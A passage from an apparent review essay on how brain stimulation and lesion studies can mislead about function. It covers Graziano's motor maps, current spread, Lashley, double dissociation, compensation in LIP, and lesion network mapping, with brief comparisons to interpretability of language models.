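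In his commentary *Stimulating research on motor cortex* (2002), Peter Strick cautioned that a half-second train of stimulation gives a signal time to travel through connections to other motor areas and the spinal cord. The final movement may therefore tell us about that whole network and little about the cells under the electrode.

Stimulation may also replace a site's natural output instead of adding to it. In *Hijacking Cortical Motor Output with Repetitive Microstimulation* (2011), Griffin, Hudson and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of arm muscles while two monkeys reached for and grasped an object, and stimulated the motor cortex during the movement with half-second trains at 200 pulses a second. Suppose a muscle is already active at level n, and the current alone would drive it to level s. If the current adds to the cortex's own signals, the muscle's activity should end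 up near n + s. If the current replaces them, the activity should end up near s, whatever n was. The results strongly favoured the second possibility. The current blocked the natural drive and substituted its own, which they called hijacking.

This matters because it offers a dull explanation for the most striking of Graziano's results. Muscles behave somewhat like springs. If the current holds two opposing muscles at fixed levels, so that one pulls a joint towards angle θ₁ with stiffness k₁ and the other towards θ₂ with stiffness k₂, the joint comes to rest at

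θ* = (k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

The formula does not include the starting angle. If two equally stiff muscles pull an elbow towards 40° and 120°, it settles at 80° whether it started at 30° or 150°. A constant final posture therefore need not mean that the cortex represents that posture, because an electrode that drove a fixed set of muscles would have the same effect.

In *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, Capaday (2022) stimulated the motor cortex of anaesthetised cats with the limb starting in different positions, tracking the paw in three dimensions and recording 8 to 12 forelimb muscles. Trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds activated the same muscles, and he concluded that the site's output is a pattern of muscle activation rather than a controlled path through space. This counts against Graziano's reading. It also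 somewhat weakens Strick's, because if long trains worked by recruiting distant areas, they would be expected to activate muscles that short trains did not. Anaesthesia may have limited that spread, however, so the evidence against Strick's reading is not decisive.

Graziano's side also has some good evidence. A 50-millisecond twitch is hardly more natural than a 500-millisecond reach, so critics cannot treat the older maps as the neutral standard. Tyson Aflalo and Graziano (2006) recorded from motor cortex while monkeys moved freely and found that the cells were partly tuned to the posture in which a movement ended. Stimulation also evokes a small set of synergies, groups of muscles that the nervous system activates together, and these resemble the synergies in natural movement. In *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior*, Overduin, d'Avella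 and colleagues (2014) found that the cortex preferentially encodes these same synergies while a monkey grasps objects, though they acknowledge the doubts about long, strong trains of stimulation.

These recordings link the evoked effect in the motor cortex to ordinary activity, as recordings did more fully for MT. Without them, the evoked reach would show only that the site can drive the arm to the mouth, and because of the hijacking result, watching more such reaches would show nothing further.

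### Where the current goes

All of these experimenters assumed that they knew roughly which cells they were stimulating. The usual picture was a ball of active cells around the electrode tip that grows as the current rises. Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009), in *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, checked this by watching the cortex around a stimulating electrode with two-photon calcium imaging, a microscope technique in which individual cells brighten when they fire.

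The active cells were sparse and scattered among inactive ones rather than packed in a ball, and some were millimetres from the tip, even at low currents. This is probably because the current mostly excites axons, the long fibres that carry a cell's output, within a few tens of micrometres of the tip. A cell fires if one of its fibres passes through that small volume, wherever its body lies. Harvard Medical School's announcement of the result, *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain* (2009), raised the prospect of reinterpreting earlier research in the field. A site named by the position of the electrode tip may contain few of the cells that produced the effect.

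The directly excited cells then excite others. Hao, Riehle and Brochier (2016), in *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex*, implanted a square grid of electrodes, 4 millimetres on a side, in the motor cortex of two monkeys. They sent single pulses, mostly of 40 µA, through one electrode at a time and recorded at the others. Cells up to 4 millimetres away became more active, close to the longest distance the grid could test. The response weakened exponentially with distance and reached more distant cells later. It also spread farther in some directions than in others.

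Stronger stimulation does not always reach farther. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018), in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, imaged the whisker area of anaesthetised rats with a dye sensitive to the voltage across cell membranes. Pulses of 80 µA produced activity that spread over a few millimetres, at a speed that suggested it travelled along horizontal connections within the cortex. A train of 100 pulses a second activated a larger area than one of 500 pulses a second, although the faster train delivered five times the energy. Changing the pulse rate may therefore change which cells are stimulated, even when the electrode stays in place.

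Stimulation also activates distant areas, though selectively. *Cortex-wide neural interfacing via transparent polymer skulls* reports that stimulating one side of the cortex in three mice strongly activated both hemispheres. In *Different forms of effective connectivity in primate frontotemporal pathways*, Petkov, Kikuchi and colleagues (2015) stimulated anaesthetised macaques inside a brain scanner. In three of four animals, stimulating a patch of the temporal lobe that responds to voices activated a network largely confined to the temporal lobe on the same side, with almost no response in the frontal lobe. When they stimulated a second site, which the first stimulation had activated, part of the frontal lobe also responded strongly.

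Stimulating the first site activates the second, and stimulating the second activates the frontal lobe, but stimulating the first does not noticeably activate the frontal lobe. A wiring diagram alone would not have predicted this. To find out where an evoked effect arises, an experimenter has to measure how far the activity spread in that experiment.

The spread of current need not ruin an experiment. The biases produced by stimulating MT would hardly have matched the recordings unless a good share of the activated cells had the recorded preference. Cicmil and Krug report that moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres could abolish the bias, and that raising the current from 10 to 80 µA removed the directional effect and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. The MT result is specific at low current, but the experimenters had to demonstrate this because the position of the electrode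 tip did not guarantee it.

### Many places that move the eyes

Even if the current stayed where it was applied, the cells there would still have to act through others. Stimulating the superior colliculus makes a monkey's eyes jump, but so does stimulating many areas of the cortex, including V1 at the back of the brain, parts of the parietal lobe, and the frontal eye fields. Evoking an eye movement from a site therefore doesn't show that the site is the place that produces eye movements.

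Peter Schiller tested whether stimulating the cortex still evokes saccades, or rapid jumps of the eyes, after the superior colliculus is removed (*The effect of superior colliculus ablation on saccades elicited by cortical stimulation*, 1977). Stimulating the frontal eye fields still moved the eyes, but stimulating the visual cortex no longer did. Keating, Gooley and colleagues (1983) later reported the same loss for the parietal lobe. So stimulating V1, the primary visual cortex, moves the eyes only because the colliculus turns its signal into a movement. The fact that stimulating a site moves the eyes therefore doesn't show that the command for eye movements originates there.

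In an intact monkey, the frontal eye fields apparently depend heavily on the superior colliculus to move the eyes. When Doug Hanes and Robert Wurtz temporarily silenced the colliculus with drugs, in *Interaction of the Frontal Eye Field and Superior Colliculus for Saccade Generation* (2001), stimulating the frontal eye fields became much less effective at moving the eyes. Schiller had removed the colliculus permanently, and the brain has time to adjust after such damage. The direct route that Schiller found from the frontal eye fields to the brainstem, where the final signal to the eye muscles originates, may therefore contribute little until the usual route is gone.

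The same site can also support more than one behaviour. Murphey and Maunsell (2008), in *Electrical microstimulation thresholds for behavioral detection and saccades*, found that monkeys could almost always report stimulation of the frontal eye fields at currents too weak to move their eyes. Sites that needed more current to move the eyes also tended to need more for the monkey to detect the stimulation. An experimenter who looked only for eye movements would therefore call the site motor, but might call it perceptual after training the monkey to report a sensation.

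How the rest of the brain uses a signal can depend on the task. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment by Takanori Uka and Gregory DeAngelis, who stimulated cells in MT that prefer particular depths. The current biased the monkeys' judgments of large depth differences in a noisy display, but not their comparisons of a patch with the area immediately around it, although some MT cells were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in that task too. *Microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex evokes task-dependent, spatially patterned responses* (Shelchkova, Downey and colleagues, 2023) reports that stimulating the area for touch in people produces activity in motor cortex that varies with what the person is doing. A positive or null result in one task is therefore weak evidence about another.

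### Teaching an animal to notice

Animals can also learn to respond to stimulation that at first meant nothing to them. Dona Murphey and John Maunsell showed how general this is in 2007. They trained two monkeys to report in which of two successive intervals a weak current had gone into their visual cortex. They tested sites in five areas: V1, V2, V3A, MT, and the inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to complex objects. They found a reliable threshold at every site. The current the monkeys needed rose only gently, from around 6 µA in V1 to 11 µA in inferotemporal cortex.

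These areas do very different things, yet the monkeys could use a small current in any of them to earn a reward. Testing only inferotemporal cortex might have seemed to show that it has a special role in noticing things. Pan and colleagues' control with random neurons weakened the case for their chosen neurons in much the same way.

Detecting stimulation outside V1 depends mostly on training. Monkeys detect a strong current in V1 with little preparation, but according to Cicmil and Krug they need thousands of trials to detect weak currents there, or to reliably detect any current in the later visual areas. Histed, Ni and Maunsell (2012) similarly concluded in their review, *Insights into cortical mechanisms of behavior from microstimulation experiments*, that subjects cannot detect stimulation of most of the cortex without extensive practice, but can learn to detect it anywhere. That may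 be slightly too broad, since Ruszala and Schieber (2025) could deliver information to monkeys through low currents in the ventral part of the network for reaching and grasping, but not through the dorsal part.

Cicmil and Krug note that the monkeys' performance improves slowly, over a time course like that of ordinary perceptual learning, which suggests that connections are changing. If the monkeys had felt the current all along and only had to work out that it mattered, their performance should have jumped once they did.

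Akitake, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Amplified cortical neural responses as animals learn to use novel activity patterns*, observed some of that change as it happened. They trained mice to release a lever when they saw a faint pattern. They then added a pulse of light that directly excited light-sensitive cells in V1, and faded out the visual pattern over a few sessions until the mice had to rely on the light pulse alone. The activity evoked by the pulse does not resemble what V1 does when a mouse sees something. Over the first six sessions, the light power the mice needed to detect the pulse fell to 37% of its initial level. In one mouse that trained for about 90 sessions, it fell from 0.38 to 0.0002 milliwatts.

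The researchers imaged V1 during those six sessions and found that its response to stimulation at matched powers grew about 1.7-fold. Control mice that received the same stimulation and rewards in mock training sessions showed no such growth, so the change came from learning and not from repeated light. V1's response to ordinary visual stimuli hardly changed. Some of the learning had therefore happened at the stimulated site, and measuring that site only after training would have recorded a response that the training had helped to produce.

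Learning to detect stimulation can also impair vision. Amy Ni and Maunsell, in work that Cicmil and Krug discuss, trained monkeys to detect currents of 6 to 10 µA in a small part of V1. The monkeys became worse at seeing faint stimuli in the matching part of the visual field. When they practised the visual task again, their vision recovered and their sensitivity to the current declined. Cone, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds*, obtained thresholds below 50 µA at every one of more than 250 sites in V1, but with repeated stimulation the threshold rose by about 3.8% for every 1,000 trials. These results do not fully agree with Akitake's on whether practice makes a site more or less sensitive, and the species and the means of stimulation differ. But all of them indicate that a site may change during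 an experiment.

Rats have even learned to use a sense they did not evolve. In *Neuroprosthesis Gives Rats the Ability to Touch Infrared Light* (2013), the experimenters attached an infrared detector to the heads of adult rats and connected it to electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch. After training, the rats could distinguish infrared sources and navigate by them. Whisker cortex can therefore drive infrared-guided behaviour, although it cannot have done so before the experiment.

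The effect of stimulating a site can change even when the animal is not working for a reward. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes an experiment in which Jackson and colleagues had a monkey carry a small device for two days, awake and asleep. Each time a cell fired at one site in the motor cortex, the device stimulated a second site. Before this, current at the first site had moved one muscle and current at the second another. Afterwards, current at the first site activated both muscles, apparently because its connections to the second site had grown stronger. The output of a third, uninvolved site stayed the same. Two maps of this cortex, made two days apart with identical methods, would have differed on what the first site does.

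### Spread, downstream readout and learning

The failures above have three causes, and each leads to a different mistake. When activity spreads, the experimenter attributes to the tissue at the electrode tip an effect that cells millimetres away may have produced. Downstream readout misleads even if the current stays local, because the effect of a signal also depends on what lies outside the stimulated site. The colliculus turns activity in V1 into an eye movement, and a rat's cage helps determine whether stimulation leads to eating or gnawing. With learning, the link between site and behaviour is real, but it may exist only because the experimenter trained the animal.

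Each cause calls for a different check. Imaging or recording at other sites can show how far the activity spread. Silencing a downstream structure, or changing the task, can show what the effect depends on beyond the site. Testing untrained animals, or withholding any reward for following the current, helps rule out learning. Passing one check does not rule out the other two causes. For example, when Akitake and colleagues moved their spot of light to other parts of V1, the mice stopped responding. The effect was therefore specific to the trained site, but training had still created it.

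The MT experiment answers two of the three objections fairly well. Stimulating neighbouring places produced opposite biases, which argues against the current spreading widely. The monkeys were also rewarded for judging the dots correctly whether or not the current was on, so they had nothing to gain by learning to follow it. Readout by other areas is harder to exclude, because a decision about which light to look at must involve areas that receive MT's signals. Stimulation alone also could not show how much a monkey would lose without MT, so Newsome and colleagues needed the lesions as well.

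## The case that lesions mislead about function

Stimulation cannot show what an animal would lose without a site, so the natural next step is to remove the site and see what fails. A behaviour may then fail because the damage has upset intact tissue elsewhere, though researchers usually take the failure to mean that the site is responsible for the behaviour. A behaviour may also survive because other tissue has taken over the work, even though researchers usually take its survival to mean that the site is irrelevant.

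### Lashley's search for the memory trace

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent about thirty years looking for the place where animals keep what they have learned. In the experiments reported in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he taught rats to run mazes and destroyed parts of their cortex before or after the training. The location of the damage seemed to make little difference. If one patch of cortex had held the memory of a maze, only the rats that lost that patch should have forgotten it. Instead, rats made more errors the more cortex they had lost, particularly in the harder mazes. Lashley called this dependence on amount "mass action", and he called the apparent ability of one part of an area to do the work of another "equipotentiality".

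In *In Search of the Engram* (1950), Karl Lashley reviewed his attempts to find the engram, the physical trace of a memory. Rats still ran their mazes after he cut through the cortex to separate its sensory areas from its motor areas. Monkeys that had learned to open latched boxes could still open them after he removed their motor cortex, once the paralysis had passed. He concluded that nobody could isolate a memory trace anywhere in the nervous system, and joked that the evidence seemed to make learning impossible.

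Some of Lashley's results did point to a specific place in the brain. Rats that had learned to choose the brighter of two alleys lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex. But they relearned it in about as many trials as they had first needed, so other tissue must have learned it the second time. If he had stopped at the first result, he would have thought that only the visual cortex could support the habit.

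Lashley had good evidence against a single store in the cortex for the maze habit, but his conclusion that the trace spreads throughout a region whose parts are equivalent is harder to defend. Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat finds its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If the rat stores each kind of cue in a different place, a large lesion will destroy more of these stores than a small one, and the result will look like mass action even though every cue has a definite location. The memory could also have been below the cortex, where Lashley did much less damage. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any given fact resembles equipotentiality. Hunter's objection applies to it too, because a fact that a model stores in several definite places could survive damage to any one of them.

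### The howling radio and the cat that saw again

Lashley found no specific loss, but in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961), the British psychologist Richard Gregory argued that specific losses can mislead just as badly. If removing a resistor makes a radio howl, it would be silly to say that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The resistor probably helped to set the working conditions of an amplifier, and without it the amplifier began to feed its output back into its input. Removing any of several other resistors might cause the same howl. Yet when brain damage released some unwanted activity, physiologists had named the damaged tissue a "suppressor region".

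Gregory argued that a lesion shows what the rest of the system does without the missing part. Inferring what the part did requires some idea of how the system works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tried the same reasoning on a simulated microprocessor, whose workings they already knew.

James Sprague demonstrated the problem in *Interaction of Cortex and Superior Colliculus in Mediation of Visually Guided Behavior in the Cat* (1966). He removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side, and the cat stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of its visual field. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the first lesion, the cat began to turn towards objects in the blind half again. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi had a similar effect.

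The usual explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a colliculus makes the cat turn whenever its total input reaches 2. It receives 3 from the eye, 3 from the cortex on its own side, and −3 from the opposite side of the midbrain. In the intact cat the total is 3, and the cat turns. Removing the cortex lowers the total to 0, and the cat appears blind on one side. Removing the inhibition as well brings the total back to 3, and the cat turns again even though the cortex is still missing.

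The second lesion removed an imbalance that the first had created, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that the cat cannot orient to objects without its visual cortex, or from the second that the opposite colliculus exists to prevent the cat from seeing. The explanation in terms of the two colliculi also needed correcting, because later experiments by Sprague's group traced at least part of the inhibition to fibres from another midbrain structure, the substantia nigra, that only pass through the connection he had cut.

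### Double dissociation

If a patient with brain damage can no longer do task A but can still do task B, task A may simply be harder. So neuropsychologists look for a second patient who can do A but not B. Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pair of results a double dissociation in 1955, and many researchers have treated it as the best evidence that the brain has separate parts for the two tasks.

In a double dissociation, each of two patients does better than the other on one of two tasks. This rules out a single resource behind both tasks, provided that having more of the resource never makes anyone worse at either one. If there were such a resource, the patient with more of it left would do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

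It doesn't follow that there are two parts, one for each task. Suppose that two routes, d and m, both help with both tasks, but to different degrees:

score on A = 2d + m

score on B = d + 2m

Suppose two tasks, A and B, both depend on two routes, d and m, each of which equals 1 when intact and 0 when lost. The score on A is 2d + m, and the score on B is d + 2m. A healthy person scores 3 on both tasks. A patient who loses d scores 1 on A and 2 on B, while a patient who loses m scores 2 on A and 1 on B. This is a double dissociation, even though both tasks use both routes.

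David Plaut found something similar in an artificial neural network in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). Brain damage can impair the reading of concrete words such as "chair" and abstract words such as "truth" to different degrees. Most patients with such a difference read concrete words better, but Elizabeth Warrington reported one in 1981 who read abstract words better. Plaut examined a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections ran from spelling to meaning, and another acted on the meaning units and corrected a partly wrong pattern towards the nearest known meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the correction helped them more.

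Plaut's network did worse on abstract words when he damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, and worse on concrete words when he severely damaged the correcting connections. These are different parts of the network, one for mapping and the other for correcting, so a defender of the method could say that the double dissociation found a real division. But the pattern of errors would suggest a different division, with one part for concrete words and another for abstract ones. Plaut also compared many individual simulated lesions, and the variation among them raised doubts about relying on single patients, as much of the evidence in this field does.

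In *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain*, Martha Farah (1994) traced much of this trouble to what she called the locality assumption, that after damage to one component the others go on working as before. If this is true, a patient behaves like a normal mind with one part missing. Farah argued that the assumption is probably false for a brain whose parts constantly exchange signals, and gave three cases where a model without it explains the data at least as well.

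Some patients with brain damage know much less about living things than about man-made objects, which suggests that the brain has a separate store for each. Martha Farah and James McClelland built a network that instead had separate stores for visual and functional knowledge. Because people describe living things more by their appearance, damage to the visual store impaired knowledge of living things most. It also impaired functional knowledge of living things, although the functional store was intact, because too few features remained to support one another. A researcher who assumed that damage to one store leaves the other working normally would have concluded that the functional store was damaged too.

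Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell (2000) tested inferences from lesions more generally in *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions*. They simulated damage to parts of the network that joins the cortex to the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and calculated how far activity would fall elsewhere. Every conventional form of inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. The simulation shows that a wiring pattern based on real brains is enough to produce such errors, but it depends on assumptions about how activity spreads, so it can't show how often neuropsychologists have made them.

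### Silencing a site and destroying it

Work from Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard shows that briefly silencing a brain area can also mislead, though in a different way from a lesion. Reversible inactivation may avoid some of the problems with lesions, because the animal serves as its own control and the brain has little time to reorganise if the inactivation lasts only minutes.

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart, a task that requires precise timing but no dexterity. The rats developed their own elaborate sequences of movements to fill the delay. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training did not master the task, but rats that lost it after training kept performing the learned sequence. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of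 habit* (2015), Ölveczky, who led the study, had assumed, like nearly everyone in his field, that such learned movements originate in the motor cortex.

The motor cortex is therefore needed for learning this skill but not for performing it. Olveczky (2015), in slides on the work, compared 15 intact rats with 11 that had no motor cortex during training, and depicted the circuits below the cortex as able to produce the learned movements by themselves. An experimenter who had damaged the motor cortex only before training could easily have concluded that it is needed to perform the skill. The result agrees with Lashley's observations of monkeys with latched boxes. It applies to movements that don't require fine finger control, since the motor cortex's role in that control is well established.

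Timothy Otchy, Steffen Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared permanent damage with temporary silencing in *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations*. Briefly silencing the motor cortex of trained rats severely disrupted their learned movements, although rats with permanent lesions of the same area had kept them. They found the same mismatch in zebra finches, which learn a courtship song. Silencing a nucleus called Nif badly degraded the song, yet birds recovered their song after Nif was permanently destroyed.

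Recordings from HVC, a nucleus that receives signals from Nif and controls the song, explained the difference in the finches. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed activity in HVC. After a permanent lesion, HVC's activity returned to normal over a few days, and the song recovered with it. HVC seems to need a certain level of input to work, and it seems to adjust its own excitability when that input drops. So Nif helps keep HVC in a state where it can produce the song, much as Gregory's resistor supported the amplifier.

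The permanent lesion and the temporary silencing had similar effects at first and differed only later. Neurocritic (2015), in *This Week in Neuroblunders Optogenetics*, points to the paper's statement that some of the first songs after the lesion were severely degraded and did not resemble the bird's earlier song. Karl Deisseroth, who helped develop the use of light to control nerve cells, was not surprised by the difference. He thinks any manipulation may reveal only part of the picture because the brain operates on several time scales (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

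Recovery is hard to interpret too. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an argument that recovery from a permanent lesion marks an area with a permissive role, one that allows other areas to work without supplying the content of the behaviour. But an area that did supply the content could also recover if other tissue learned to replace it. The recordings from HVC make the permissive reading likely for Nif. Without such recordings, we would know only that a bird that sings again after a few days no longer needs the lost area.

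Lesions can mislead when the brain has more than one way to do something. The system that moves the eyes, for example, has two routes to the brainstem. According to *Methods matter*, a review of temporary and permanent lesions in animals, a monkey that permanently loses either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus has only temporary trouble with eye movements, but a monkey that loses both has lasting trouble. Removing one area at a time and testing the monkey a few months later would suggest that neither matters, though each can be used for eye movements without being needed for them.

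*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster form of compensation in mice. Cells in a motor area on both sides of the brain stay active while a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity returned to the normal pattern soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other. The paper compares this general kind of compensation with self-repair in language models, in which later components partly make up for one that a researcher has removed.

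### Area LIP

Studies of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal lobe in monkeys, have produced almost every combination of these results. Researchers study it with the same kind of moving-dots task that Newsome and colleagues used in MT. While a monkey is deciding, the activity of many LIP cells rises or falls with the accumulating evidence, as expected if the cells were computing the decision.

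Timothy Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Michael Shadlen (2006) stimulated LIP cells that represented one of the two targets. The monkeys chose that target slightly more often, and their response times changed in a way consistent with a small change in the accumulated evidence. The stimulation and recording results were therefore consistent, as they had been in MT. But Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP with muscimol and found no effect on the monkeys' decisions. Silencing MT in the same task badly impaired those decisions, so the method could reveal a deficit.

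Perhaps the monkeys' decisions do not depend on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), and its cells only reflect a decision made elsewhere. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* mentions this possibility and suggests that LIP's activity could be feedback from other regions. If so, the stimulation showed only that LIP can drive a choice.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, thought other tissue might have hidden the effect, and made two changes. They mapped the part of LIP whose cells stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and silenced most of it in one hemisphere, about 1.5 times the volume Katz's group had silenced. They also followed the monkeys' choices trial by trial through each session.

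The experiment used four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of a pair of targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol to silence LIP. In the fourth, cells in LIP made an artificial receptor that silenced them when the monkey received the drug clozapine. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, which is the side the silenced area represents, less often than before (p ≤ 0.02 for each).

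In most sessions, the bias then shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions than in the first. Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout, so the tissue had not recovered. At the end of sessions, two of the monkeys chose between treats held up on either side, and they still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. The compensation was therefore specific to the task they had been practising.

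This could explain why earlier experiments found so little. Suppose the bias starts at some size b and falls steadily to zero over the first 500 trials of a 1,500-trial session. Its average over the session is only b/6, which noise could easily hide. The smaller injections in those experiments may have weakened the bias further and left more working cells nearby to take over. Jeurissen and colleagues did not vary the injected volume, so they can't say how much each factor matters, but in the monkey that received clozapine, the bias grew with the dose. That monkey showed no reduction in bias across sessions, perhaps because the changing doses masked it.

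The biased choices are reasonable evidence that these monkeys used LIP when they decided, and their recovery shows that they did not need it for long. Jeurissen and colleagues summarize this as "causation does not imply necessity". They don't know which tissue takes over. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reviews two brain-imaging studies in which silencing LIP increased activity in connected regions of both hemispheres. In one of them, the increase was largest in the frontal eye fields. These regions are candidates, but it is still uncertain whether their increased activity restores the behaviour.

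### Strokes follow the blood vessels

Experimenters can at least choose where to damage an animal's brain. In people, researchers have to rely mostly on damage caused by disease, especially strokes. In the standard method, they collect brain scans from many patients and divide the scans into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they test whether patients with damage there are more likely to have a particular deficit. The voxels that pass the test make up the map for that deficit.

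The method treats damage to each voxel as independent of damage to the others, but a stroke damages many voxels together because it destroys whatever one blood vessel supplied. Suppose that a function depends on area A and not on area B. A stroke destroys B and the front half of A in 20 patients, and B and the back half of A in 20 others. All 40 lose the function, because damage to either half of A is enough. But each half of A is destroyed in only 20 of them, while B is destroyed in all 40, so the test will wrongly identify B as the area the function depends on.

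Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is in practice. They used real scans from 581 stroke patients but simulated the deficits, because nobody knows the true location of the functions behind real ones.

1. They chose one voxel and declared it to be the seat of an imaginary function.
2. They labelled each patient as affected if the stroke had damaged that voxel.
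3. They ran the standard test on the labelled patients.
4. They measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the region that the test identified.

Mah and colleagues repeated this simulation for 90,469 voxels. The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to move a function into a different lobe. The errors tended to point along the branches of the blood vessels. Adding patients would reduce random errors but not these, so a second study with the same method will reproduce them. The average error was about the same when they made the imaginary function depend on a whole area instead of one voxel.

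Mah and colleagues then tried an example that resembles a real dispute. Patients with spatial neglect ignore one side of the world, and researchers had linked the condition to a parietal area, to a frontal area, and to the superior temporal gyrus, which lies between the two. Mah and colleagues invented a deficit that followed damage to either the parietal or the frontal area. The standard test placed it mostly in the superior temporal gyrus, which they had not included in the deficit's definition. The data behind the temporal account of neglect could therefore have arisen without any contribution from that region, though the account may still be right.

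Their remedy was a machine-learning classifier that considers damage to all voxels together. It recovered both areas in this example, but it needs hundreds or thousands of patients and can't separate two areas that strokes always damage together. Its advantages also depend on the researcher's goal. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, a 2026 simulation study, recommends voxel-by-voxel tests for researchers who mainly want to avoid missing a relevant region. It adds that the resulting maps include many irrelevant voxels and that researchers should limit the causal conclusions they draw from them.

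### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Lesions in different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. Since about 2015, many researchers have explained this with lesion network mapping, which assumes that the lesions all disrupt one network. The method combines patients' scans with a map of functional connectivity, which records how closely activity in each pair of places rises and falls together in healthy people. Researchers look up which places are connected to each lesion, then average the results across patients.

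van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that the published networks for very different conditions looked alike. They showed that the procedure amounts to little more than this:

map(r) = [C(m₁, r) + C(m₂, r) + … + C(m_S, r)] / S

Here C(i, r) is the connectivity between sites i and r in healthy people, and m₁ to m_S are the lesion sites of the S patients. If the lesions are scattered across the brain, the average of C(i, r) over the lesion sites is close to its average over all sites i. The average over all sites measures how strongly r is connected to the brain in general, and it does not depend on the patients' symptom.

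With sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical size for such studies, the maps already correlated with general connectivity at more than 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also moved the lesions to random places and got maps that closely resembled the originals. Of the 102 published networks they reanalysed, 78 showed a significant trace of general connectivity. The researchers concluded that the method has little ability to identify what is specific to a disorder.

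Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two of the method's leading proponents, replied in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) that careful studies already compare each map with maps from other conditions, and that van den Heuvel and colleagues had not run this check. Martijn van den Heuvel doubts that further tests can help when every map comes from the same connectivity data. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, thinks the truth lies between these positions, because the critics did not show that the maps contain no specific information.

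*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) offers some evidence for that middle position. The researchers moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only the parts of the real map that exceeded what the random sets produced. Lesions that impair vision still mapped to the visual cortex, and lesions that cause amnesia to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex. But nothing remained of the map for migraine, which came from 11 lesions, or of maps from mixed and artificial lesions. In a similar comparison by van den Heuvel and colleagues, 70 of 78 maps failed. So some lesion networks may be real, but a map that has not passed such a test is poor evidence of a real network.

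In an email quoted in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Fox also argued that the most important test is whether the method helps patients, which several clinical trials are now examining. A trial could show whether stimulating a target relieves a symptom, but not whether the lesions caused the symptom by disrupting the mapped network, since a target can work for other reasons, as a weight edit can.

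### What lesions can still establish

None of the critics wants to abandon lesion studies. Mah and colleagues say that showing a function fails without a region is arguably the strongest test of that region's role, and scans of healthy people cannot provide this test. The best-known human example is the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting new memories after a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus and some of the tissue around it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* says the main strength of such cases is the causal link between damage and deficit, and their limit is that researchers cannot rule out other differences that existed before the damage. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* adds that modern studies often include hundreds of patients. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance differences between patients, but not the bias from blood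 vessels.

The form of a deficit can be more informative than its existence. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus on one side slowed monkeys' difficult judgements more than their easy ones. For the hardest judgements, the added delay was about five times the delay in simple eye movements, so slower eye movements could not explain it. The pattern fits a theory in which the colliculus helps to end a decision once there is enough evidence. Silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) produced a bias without this pattern. A theory that predicts which judgements will slow down, and by how much, is easier to disprove than one that predicts only that something will go wrong.

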